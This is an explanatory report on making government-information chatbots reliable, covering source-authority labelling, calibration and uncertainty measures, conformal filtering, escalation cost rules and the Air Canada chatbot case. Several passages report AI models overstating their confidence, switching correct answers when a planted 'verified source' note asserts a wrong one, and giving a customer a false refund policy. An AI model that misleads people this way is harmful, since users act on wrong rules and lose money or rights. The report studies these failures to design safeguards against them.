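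Press releases need particular caution. Di Tunno explained in a reply to a reader that AI systems quote them when they contain specific figures, particularly if the guidance has changed since. A retrieval system may rank a press release above a table of fees because the release states one figure in a clear sentence, even though its date should mark it as a historical record. The replacement field should therefore link each press release to the guidance that now covers the subject. Where no link exists, the kind field at least shows that the passage is an official claim from a particular day.

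DBT is also testing a notice that gives the dates of a page's last and next reviews, with reviews at least every six months. People in its research trusted pages more when they saw the notice. The next review date is arguably more useful for a labelling system, because the software can stop treating the page as correct after that date.

### Asking a model to judge

Where the metadata is missing or doubtful, a builder can ask a language model to judge the source. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, tested whether models can do this, using three datasets:

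- DomainAuth contains 10,000 websites, each with a score from 0 to 9 based on PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed at Stanford University, which scores a page highly if other high-scoring pages link to it.
- EntityAuth contains 22,000 basketball players, films and songs. The researchers scored each by the number of language editions of Wikipedia that have an article about it.
- RAGAuth contains 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, each with ten web pages. The researchers deliberately mixed sites with high and low PageRank scores.

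The researchers tested five fairly small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The models rated sources one at a time, in pairs or in lists, and the researchers compared the resulting order with the order by score. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

For websites, the best result was 0.75, from the largest model, which was given only the sites' names. The best results were close to 0.9 for films and basketball players but only 0.53 for songs. These models had evidently learned a good deal about which names are prominent.

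Showing a model some text from each website often made its ratings worse. With lists of ten sites, the largest model's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and one Llama model's from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues suspect that the style of long, varied extracts distracts the model. Models that rated one site at a time lost much less, and some improved slightly. Text helped a great deal when two sites had nearly equal scores. The largest model picked the higher-scoring site in 37 per cent of these pairs from the names alone, which is worse than chance, and in 73 per cent with text.

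The third dataset was used to test whether authority ratings improve answers. A model rated the ten pages for each question by their web addresses alone, then answered from the top one, three or five. The models answered between 51 and 58 per cent of the questions correctly without a filter, and between 63 and 77 per cent with the authority filter. The model that improved most went from 70 correct answers out of 120 to 92. Choosing pages by relevance instead lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, which fits the earlier point that a relevant passage may not be authoritative.

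This is decent evidence that a chatbot searching the open web should pay attention to who runs a site, but weaker evidence about a service that uses only official sources. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, and the unfiltered systems scored close to that, so they had a lot of room to improve. The questions came from subjects where misinformation is common, and the mixture of good and bad sites gave the filter plenty to remove. The models were also far behind those available in late 2026, which would probably rate sources better.

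### Why popularity is not official standing

The scores are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to label guidance, because PageRank measures a site's position in the web of links and Wikipedia counts measure fame. In DomainAuth, the 34 social media sites averaged 6.0, slightly above the 378 government sites, which averaged 5.7. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, scored 2. A model gave it 9, which the benchmark counts as a large error, although the department is plainly the authority on its own schools.

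Yao and colleagues recognise this and rightly attribute it to the score rather than the model, but it makes a correlation of 0.75 hard to interpret. Some of the missing 0.25 comes from the models' mistakes and some from cases where their ratings are more accurate than PageRank. A benchmark built from official registers of public bodies would be more useful here, though harder to assemble for the whole web.

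GOV.UK hosts different kinds of text, so even a perfect score for each website could not tell them apart. A builder can instead ask the model the narrower question of which kind of text a passage is. The prompt would define the five kinds and include the passage, the paragraphs on either side, and the page's title, issuer, type and headings. The model would choose a kind, name the speaker and quote the words that justify its choice. The prompt should also allow it to reply that it cannot tell. Long lists of extracts caused the worst results in the benchmark, which is some reason to label passages one at a time, but the benchmark's task was different enough that a builder should also try labelling them in batches. The test should use a few hundred hand-labelled passages, including many that are hard to classify.

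### Separating opinion from fact within a passage

A single label for a whole passage can still be too coarse. Suppose a consultation summary reads: "Most respondents felt the fee was too high. The fee is £100." The first sentence reports the respondents' opinion and the second states a fact about the current rules, but a search for either will probably return both.

Researchers in language processing have long trained software to classify sentences as subjective or objective, largely by their wording. This works best on openly evaluative language, so it would have a fair chance of flagging the politician's praise for NATO. It would be less useful for the White House's account of its tariff formula. The £13.18 estimate would also be hard to flag, because a forecast and a rule can be equally neutral in tone.

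Official guidance is full of words such as "should" and "reasonable", which would suggest an opinion in a newspaper column. A filter trained on news or reviews could therefore give a lower score to sentences that tell people what a public body expects of them.

For official sources, it is more useful to identify who is speaking. The software can check each sentence for quotation marks and phrases such as "respondents told us" or "the Commission recommends", and start a new passage wherever the speaker changes. It also has to check the previous paragraph, because a paragraph that begins "They also argued" doesn't make sense without it. If the software can't separate two speakers, the label should list both, and the model should not present anything from the passage as a rule unless another source supports it.

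A speaker's honesty is separate from their authority. Yao and colleagues note that some research on fake news uses a speaker's record of true and false statements to judge new ones. That record may help to estimate whether a minister's claim is correct, but even a minister who has never made a mistake cannot change a fee by mentioning a different one in a speech.

### A label for the minimum wage page

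In December 2026, the Low Pay Commission's advice on "Minimum wage rates for 2027" and the matching row of GOV.UK's table of rates need different labels, even though the adult rate in both is £13.21.

| Field | The Commission's advice | The April 2027 row in the table of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Low Pay Commission | UK government |
| Kind of text | Official analysis, in the form of advice to ministers | Official guidance |
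| Dates in force | None, because advice does not take effect | From 1 April 2027, if Parliament approves the regulations |
| Replacement | The government announced its decision on 28 October 2026; use the table of rates | Not replaced |
| Jurisdiction | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
| Speaker | The Commission | The government |

GOV.UK's metadata correctly gives the issuer and the kind of text for the Commission's page. Publishers also have to record any UK nation that a publication does not cover, which gives the jurisdiction. The dates and the replacement are harder to fill in, because a person or a model has to read the text and know about the Budget announcement. Someone also has to update the field in any year when ministers reject the advice.

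The figure a source gives doesn't show how to label that source. Cominetti's post is commentary, even though it also gives the new adult rate as £13.21. A chatbot could use the post to explain why the Commission was cautious, but should take the rate from the table.

Sometimes neither the metadata nor the model can establish what kind of text a passage is. The safest rule is to treat no passage as official guidance by default. The model may use an unidentified passage for background, but must describe it as a document of uncertain standing. It should not rely on the passage alone to tell someone what they owe, what they can claim or when a deadline falls. It should be similarly careful when the date or jurisdiction is blank, because it cannot assume that the rule is in force or applies to the user. Leaving a field blank is better than guessing, since models tend to defer to text marked as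 authoritative.

A person should label the remaining passages, but there may be a lot of them. If the methods fail on only 1 per cent of an index the size of GOV.UK Chat's, about 7,000 passages will be left. Staff should start with those the search software retrieves most often. Ranking them by human visits to the pages would give the wrong order, as DBT's 150 forgotten pages show.

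## Measuring doubt about the answer and its source

Even with careful labelling, a label may be wrong, the search may miss the best passage, or the model may misread the passage it gets. A system therefore needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right before it decides what to do with a question. It can do this in several ways, but each becomes unreliable in conditions that a public service will meet.

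### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches results, so that about 90 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester takes a set of marked answers, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

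ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right (0.80), and gives 40 answers a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right (0.65). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, an average gap of eight percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The ECE does not show that the system is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

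ECE also changes with the choice of bins. The Brier score doesn't use bins. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.81 to the sum being averaged, while one given with 0.5 confidence adds 0.25.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same score. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot show which answers are wrong. Testers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. A service needs scores that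 rank answers well to choose which ones to hold back, and well-calibrated scores to predict how many errors will remain among the rest.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software can record the probability of each token the model chose and add up the logarithms:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token_i | question, earlier tokens)

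Longer answers get lower total log probabilities, so the software usually divides the total by the number of tokens. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities, but not every company lets customers see them.

These probabilities reflect doubt about wording as well as facts. A model may assign a high probability to £13.21 as the 2027 wage but split evenly between "will be" and "rises to", which lowers the score even though both phrasings give the same answer.

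The problem is worse in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, as many current models do. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found that the final answer token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning went wrong. They tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on common-sense questions and measured an ECE of 0.168. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers made the model more accurate but only lowered the ECE to 0.148. Training it directly on the correct answers lowered the ECE to 0.060 but improved accuracy less.

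Switching reasoning on can even reverse what a high answer probability indicates. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In the 8B model, a high answer probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off and of a wrong answer with it on. A builder who changes this setting after calibrating a service therefore has to calibrate it again.

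### Asking the model for a number

A builder who cannot see token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Some questions needed careful arithmetic, while others had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

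Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 on its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.053. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score, and Flash-Lite did worst despite being one of Google's newer models in the test. All 15 models are now at least a generation old, so the spread matters more than the ranking. A builder cannot assume that a capable model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

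Stated confidence can be much further off on other tasks. In one set of tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The worst cases were those where the models' token probabilities did show doubt. Some replies also contained no confidence figure that software could read. A service should treat a missing figure as low confidence, or these answers will not be caught by the check.

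*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The internal activations of the models it examined contained well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence the models stated was nearly unrelated to it. A model may therefore contain this information even when asking for its confidence does not reveal it.

### Sampling several answers

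Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the answers differ in meaning rather than wording, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

Their method samples about ten answers, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each one implies the other. "The capital is Paris" and "It's Paris" go together, while "It's Lyon" starts a new group. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups:

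SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

In the simpler version of the method, p_c is the share of answers in group c. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0. If ten answers have ten different meanings, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

Suppose a chatbot in May 2026 answers ten times from the Low Pay Commission's report. Seven answers call £13.18 the set rate for April 2027, and three call it a projection. The entropy is

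−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.61 nats

That is close to 0.69, the highest possible value for two groups, which is a reason to doubt the answer. But the entropy does not show which group is right. A majority vote would pick the wrong one here, because the figure was a projection. The calculation also works only if the comparison step separates the two groups. If the prompt asks whether two answers give the same wage, the comparing model would put all ten in one group, and the entropy would be 0. The builder should tell the model to treat "is set at" and "may be" as different answers.

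Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. Farquhar and colleagues did not give the models source passages, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The result therefore shows that the method can detect when a model is guessing from memory, which is not the main danger in a service that retrieves documents.

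When every sample relies on the same misleading passage, the answers will probably agree, and the method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the method on wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied.

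Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same error. In all ten of Althoubi's comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, typically by about 13 percentage points. Unanimous answers from a reasoning model are therefore weaker evidence of correctness than they look. But the models also made fewer errors overall with reasoning on, so it may still be worth using.

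Using a different model as a checker can help. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which one model kept repeating an error, and found that a larger model from another company did the same on only 9.6 per cent of them. Those models were answering from memory, though, and two models that read the same mislabelled forecast would probably make the same mistake more often.

### How the scores compare on retrieved passages

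*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting false answers on 17 datasets. One dataset, RAGTruth, tests answers that a model writes from supplied passages, as a public-service chatbot would. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four small open models.

| Signal | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |
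| Average token probability | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Contradictions between sampled answers | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Semantic entropy did worst, although the test used five samples per question instead of ten, which may explain part of the drop. Token probabilities did better and took far less compute, because sampling requires generating several answers to every question. The trained classifier did best of these five, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies selling models over the internet rarely give.

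Larger models may produce better scores, but even at an AUROC of 0.74, a wrong answer scores better than a right one about a quarter of the time. None of these signals is reliable enough to be the only check on a question about someone's benefits.

### Checking the cited passage

The methods so far are based on how the model behaves, but a service that retrieves documents can also compare the answer with its source. The software splits the answer into individual claims and pairs each with the passage it cites. A checking model then estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

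A passage can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it contradicts the claim by defining them as infinite sums. Similarly, the Low Pay Commission's page is relevant to the claim that the Commission set the 2027 wage, but does not support it.

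The checker can be small. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared language models that scored claims with much smaller models built only to judge whether one text implies another. The small models scored claims about people against Wikipedia pages as well as the language models or better, using a fraction of the computing power. With models this small, a service could check every claim in every answer.

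Even good checkers make many mistakes on hard material. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which used sources in several media, the best model scored 73.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Short, plain guidance should be easier to check, but exceptions and conditions can still mislead a checker.

A builder who adds more checkers still needs people to mark examples. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that models disagree about whether a passage supports a claim, and argues that a vote among them is no more grounded in the truth than their individual judgements. With a few hundred pairs of claims and passages marked by people, the builder could measure how strict a checker is and convert its scores into probabilities.

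Exact quotation makes part of the check much easier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether models can back each medical claim with a word-for-word quotation. Ordinary software can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, but deciding whether it proves the claim still needs judgement. For a table of rates, the quotation has to include the row and column headings.

A passage can fully support a claim even when its source isn't current official guidance. If a press release or an outdated guidance page lists last year's fee, it fully supports a claim that the fee is that amount. A checker that is given only the claim and the passage will approve the claim in either case.

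### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods take a score from any of these checks and turn it into a rule with a statistical guarantee. The version that Chen and colleagues studied works like this:

1. Collect n questions of the kind the service receives, and let the system answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims, score every claim, and mark each one true or false.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off at which all the claims scoring above it are true.
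4. Sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest, and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the service will tolerate.
5. In live answers, delete every claim that does not score above the chosen cut-off.

With 99 questions and an α of 0.1, the service uses the 90th cut-off in the sorted list. The cut-off needed for a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 99. So there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it is no higher than the 90th, in which case every claim left in the answer is true. This guarantee holds even if the scores are bad, but bad scores make the system delete more true claims.

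The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new questions and answers behave like a random draw from the same pool as the test set. A Budget can break this condition within a day, because people ask more questions about next year's wage and some of the answers that testers marked as true in September become false. Changing the model or the prompt can break it too. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target.

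They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy returned to the target when they put the same proportion of false claims into the test set, but the system then deleted every claim in many more answers. An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee because it contains no false claims. A builder who reports 95 per cent factuality should also report how many answers still contained something useful.

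The guarantee is an average over all questions, as *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) notes about conformal methods. Suppose 90 per cent of questions are routine and the system answers 94 per cent of them without error. It could answer only 54 per cent of the remaining, unusual questions without error and still reach 90 per cent overall. People with unusual circumstances often need a public service most, so the builder should check the error rate for each important group of questions separately.

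Chen and colleagues also assumed that the search always supplied the right reference, but real searches can fail. According to *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a failed search invalidates the premise of such methods, and a stricter threshold cannot make up for an unreliable scorer. In May 2026, a conformal filter that checked only whether the passage supported each sentence might have kept one calling £13.18 the new wage if the passage given to the scorer was missing its warning.

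### Two probabilities

An answer that calls something a rule depends on a passage that both supports the claim and is official guidance. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) separate the problem in a similar way in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*. Their system selects passages likely to come from the correct source, then separately estimates whether the answer is consistent with them.

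Suppose the probability of support is 0.95 and the probability that the passage is official guidance is 0.80. If the two are independent, both hold with probability

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

The two kinds of error may not be independent. For example, a confusing passage may be hard both to interpret and to label. But the combined probability is between 0.75 and 0.80 however the two are related. In 100 similar cases, about 5 lack support and 20 are not guidance, so the number that pass ranges from 75, if no case has both problems, to 80, if all 5 unsupported cases are also not guidance.

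Averaging the two numbers would give 0.875, which is above the highest possible combined probability. Improving the label would help more than improving the support check. A perfect support check would raise the combined probability to only 0.80, while raising the label's probability from 0.80 to 0.95 would bring it to at least 0.90.

The system should store both numbers, because the same total can call for different replies. If support is doubtful, it should leave the claim out or look for a better passage. If only the label is doubtful, it can still report the content, but not as a rule. It can say "The Low Pay Commission estimated £13.18" if the passage supports the claim and the Commission issued it, even if the passage is not guidance. It can say "Your employer must pay £13.18" only if the passage supports that claim and is guidance.

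The rule must also be in force and apply to the user. If the system assigns this third condition a probability of 0.97, the probability that all three conditions hold is between 0.72 and 0.80.

The label's probability should come from checked examples. If reviewers look at 200 passages that the labelling model marked as guidance based on similar evidence, and agree with 160 of the labels, a reasonable estimate is 0.80.

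### How an authority label can distort confidence

A label helps the model describe a source correctly, but it can also make the model accept the source's claims too readily. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, September 2026) tested this by taking trivia questions that each model had answered correctly and adding a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note changed between 45 and 88 per cent of the correct answers to the wrong one. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the wrong answer no more often with the note than without it.

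The authority of the wording affected how often models changed their answers. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest changes and the "verified source" note the most, even though both named the same wrong answer. A control note with a neutral fact changed at most 2.9 per cent of answers. Most models also deferred more to the source than to a user who claimed to be an expert. A model that has learned not to flatter its users can therefore still accept a false claim from an official-looking document.

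Results on trivia questions probably exaggerate the problem for a public service. The note specified which answer the model should give, while an authority label only identifies the issuer and the kind of text. A service also wants the model to rely on current guidance over its memory, which may be out of date. This deference becomes dangerous when the label is wrong or the page is old. For example, the forgotten GOV.UK page with the £40 charity fee would still have been labelled as official.

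*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, January 2026) shows how another person's stated opinion affects a model's confidence. The study gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each with a line stating which option a certain person thought was correct. That person had one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician.

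Hints from higher-ranking sources generally had more influence, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. On one medical exam, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54 per cent of questions right without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered this by 2 percentage points, and a wrong hint from a physician lowered it by 36. The student's wrong hint made the model's answer probabilities more spread out, while the physician's made them more concentrated, so the model looked surer even though it was wrong more often.

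The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the token probabilities without letting the model write anything, and some models scored close to chance on the mathematics questions without a hint. A few scored better with a wrong hint than with none, which suggests that their scores without a hint were too low. The comparison between ranks is more reliable because it uses the same questions and changes only the person named.

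A single bad label could raise the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the agreement between samples, so a system that counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would be badly overconfident.

A safer design hides the label from the support checker, which receives only the claim, the passage and its headings. A separate step estimates the standing of the source. The builder can test this design by swapping the issuers' names on a few hundred passages and rerunning the check. If the support scores change, the checker is still receiving information about the issuer, perhaps because the passage names it.

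### Warning signs

Some reasons for doubt are visible in the passages and their labels. Software can check for these without relying on the model's confidence.

| Warning sign | How software can find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | Passages of the same kind, for the same place and dates, give different answers | Two GOV.UK pages give different fees for setting up a charity |
| No date | The field for dates in force is blank | A deadline for fixing a ballot signature, with no election year |
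| Only secondary sources | No retrieved passage has a label for law or official guidance | Two news reports that give the 2027 wage as £13.20 |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The place in the label does not match the user's location, or the system does not know one of them | A rule for England in an answer to someone in Scotland |

The conflict check has to compare figures of the same kind. The Low Pay Commission's earlier estimate of £13.18 does not conflict with the announced rate of £13.21, because the announced rate is a decision. A check that compared only the numbers would raise a false alarm on almost every question about next year's wage, and staff would soon ignore it.

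Agreement between sources can also mislead. Alencar and Actuarial Post both gave £13.20, but they may have taken the figure from the same place. Two articles that repeat one mistake are not independent evidence, so the software should not treat a second secondary source as confirmation.

Some secondary sources deserve more weight than others. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, requires a model to abstain if its only source is fictional or has no author or publisher. That rule would be too strict for a careful trade journal, which a system can quote if it names the journal. But a system should not tell someone what they owe based on a secondary source alone.

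A builder can turn these signs into probabilities by counting how often past answers with each sign were right. If staff have marked 200 past answers that relied on an undated passage and found 150 right, 0.75 is a better starting estimate for the next such answer than a model's stated 0.95. The builder has to repeat the count whenever the documents or the model change, and rare combinations of signs will have too few examples to give a reliable figure.

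A passage with no warning signs can still be mislabelled. If someone had marked the Low Pay Commission's April report as official guidance, the £13.18 estimate would have passed all four checks in May 2026, because it had a date, covered the whole UK, came from a public body and conflicted with no other official figure. The system's only possible warning would have been the probability attached to the label.

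## Deciding when the system should stop answering

Whether a system should give an answer that has a 90 per cent chance of being right depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. A one-in-ten risk of misquoting a small fee may be acceptable, because the user will see the real fee before paying. The same risk is much harder to accept when the answer is a deadline and a mistake could leave someone unable to vote. The builder has to choose a cut-off, the confidence below which the system stops answering. A sensible way to choose it is to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the burden of involving a person.

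### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, and W the loss from a wrong answer. Let E be the loss from an escalation, mostly staff time and the user's wait, and h the probability that the person who takes over answers wrongly.

A right answer costs nothing and a wrong one costs W, so answering costs (1 − p)W on average. Escalating costs E every time, plus W whenever the person is wrong, which averages E + hW. The system should answer when

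(1 − p)W < E + hW

Dividing by W and rearranging gives

p > 1 − E/W − h

Suppose an employer asks about the minimum wage. A wrong answer costs £100 on average, an adviser's time costs £5, and advisers get 4 per cent of such questions wrong. Escalating therefore costs £9 on average, and the cut-off for p, the probability that the system's answer is right, is 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.91. If p is 0.95, answering costs £5 on average, so the system should answer. If p is 0.85, answering costs £15, so it should pass the question to the adviser.

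The cut-off can never be higher than 1 − h, here 0.96, because E/W shrinks towards zero as W grows. However serious a mistake would be, it makes no sense to take a question from a system with a 97 per cent chance of being right and give it to a person with a 96 per cent chance.

Weak advisers make the cut-off much lower. If h were 0.51, escalating would cost £56 on average and the cut-off would fall to 0.44. It would then be better for the system to give some answers that are probably wrong than to escalate those questions. This is a good reason to measure h before launch and to look for a better option than answering or escalating.

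### Where the rule comes from

C. K. Chow published the version without h in 1970 as a rule for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories and may reject an item instead of guessing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a simple example in which a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, so the classifier should choose a category only when its probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a builder needs confidence scores that are accurate near the cut-off but can tolerate rough ones elsewhere.

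*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same cut-off for language models that can hand a decision to a person, assuming the person is always right. It draws on research into selective prediction, which studies systems that can decline to answer and measures how their errors fall as they decline more often.

A related field, learning to defer, also considers who receives the questions a system declines. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes it as an extension of abstention in which the system sends a rejected question to an outside expert, and the builder trains the model and the rule for deferring together. Few public services can retrain a model, but *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points to later methods that leave the model unchanged and train only the rule for deferring.

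This work shows that h varies between questions. Suppose the system has a 0.80 chance of being right on each of two questions, so that answering either costs £20. Advisers get the first kind wrong 2 per cent of the time, so escalating it costs £7 and the system should escalate. They get the second kind wrong 25 per cent of the time, so escalating it costs £30 and the system should answer. A builder who used the advisers' average error rate for both questions could get one of the two decisions wrong.

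### Referral as a third option

Referral takes no staff time but requires some effort from the user. Let R be the loss from that effort, and u the probability that the user ends up with a wrong answer or gives up. The expected loss from referral is then R + uW, and the system should answer only if (1 − p)W is lower than both this and the expected loss from escalation.

With R at £2 and u at 0.15, referring the employer costs £17. That is more than the £9 for a good adviser, so the cut-off stays at 0.91. But it is far less than the £56 for the weak adviser, so making referral available raises that cut-off from 0.44 to 0.83.

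Referral beats escalation when

W < (E − R) / (u − h)

provided that users make more mistakes than advisers. With a good adviser, the right-hand side is 3 / 0.11, or about £27. Below that figure the user's extra mistakes cost less than the adviser's time. The figure depends heavily on u, which is difficult to measure because people who give up rarely report it.

### Reading a cut-off from past results

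A builder who doesn't trust the confidence scores enough to put them into a formula can use past results instead. Suppose staff mark 1,000 of the system's answers, then count how many it would have given at several confidence cut-offs and how many of those were wrong. The figures in this table are invented. The last column shows the cost, at £100 for each wrong answer and £9 for each question escalated.

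| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers given | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | £5,500 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 24 | 3.4% | £5,100 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 45 | 5.3% | £5,850 |
| 0.60 | 95% | 75 | 7.9% | £7,950 |
| None | 100% | 105 | 10.5% | £10,500 |

The cheapest row is 0.90, close to the 0.91 from the formula.

The builder has to look at the error rate among the answers each lower cut-off adds, because the column of error rates shows averages that include all the easy answers. Escalating costs £9, so the service breaks even on answers that are wrong 9 per cent of the time. Lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 adds 150 answers, of which 21 (14 per cent) are wrong. Those 150 questions should therefore go to staff, even though the average error rate at 0.80 is only 5.3 per cent.

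Each increase in the cut-off prevents fewer additional errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces this pattern to Chow. Introducing a cut-off of 0.60 sends 50 questions to advisers and prevents 30 wrong answers. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 sends them another 200 questions and prevents only 14 wrong answers, and the advisers, who have a 4 per cent error rate, get about 8 of those 200 wrong.

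These samples are too small to rank neighbouring rows with confidence. Fourteen errors in 200 answers is compatible with a true error rate from about 4 to 11 per cent, so the best cut-off could be 0.95.

Staff numbers may determine the threshold anyway. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a fixed limit. If staff can take only 150 of every 1,000 questions, the service has to use a threshold of 0.80. The table shows that each extra review would cost £5 and prevent an average loss of £10, because the system gets 14 per cent of those questions wrong and advisers get 4 per cent wrong.

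### What a wrong answer costs

Finding a value for W is harder than applying the formula. It depends largely on whether the user can undo the mistake. Someone who budgets for an outdated company registration fee will see the correct fee when paying. An employer who underpays staff by 3p an hour can make up the difference later if someone notices the error. But the Arizona voter who relies on a chatbot's outdated deadline for fixing a ballot signature cannot get that vote back.

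Penalties add to the loss, for example when a false tax allowance leads someone to break the tax authority's rules. W also depends on who is asking. The 3p error is small for one worker, but an employer with 20 full-time workers would underpay them by about £1,250 a year in total. A nearby deadline also affects E, because leaving a question in a queue past the deadline can do as much harm as answering it wrongly.

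Faulty AI guidance can also harm people outside the conversation. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) reports on an Australian worker whose hopeless legal case became expensive because of faulty guidance. A hopeless case also takes up the time of the other side and the tribunal. The workload of the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal for workplace disputes, has grown by more than 70 per cent in three years, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

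If users can check an answer, fewer of them will act on a wrong one. If half of them catch a mistake before it does any damage, the average harm roughly halves. But builders should be cautious about assuming that users will check, since even journalists in the EBU's study sometimes needed hours to check a single answer. Courts have also shown little sympathy for companies that relied on users to check.

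### The Air Canada case

The best-known decision about a chatbot's wrong answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

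That was wrong, and the reply itself linked to Air Canada's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot, and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

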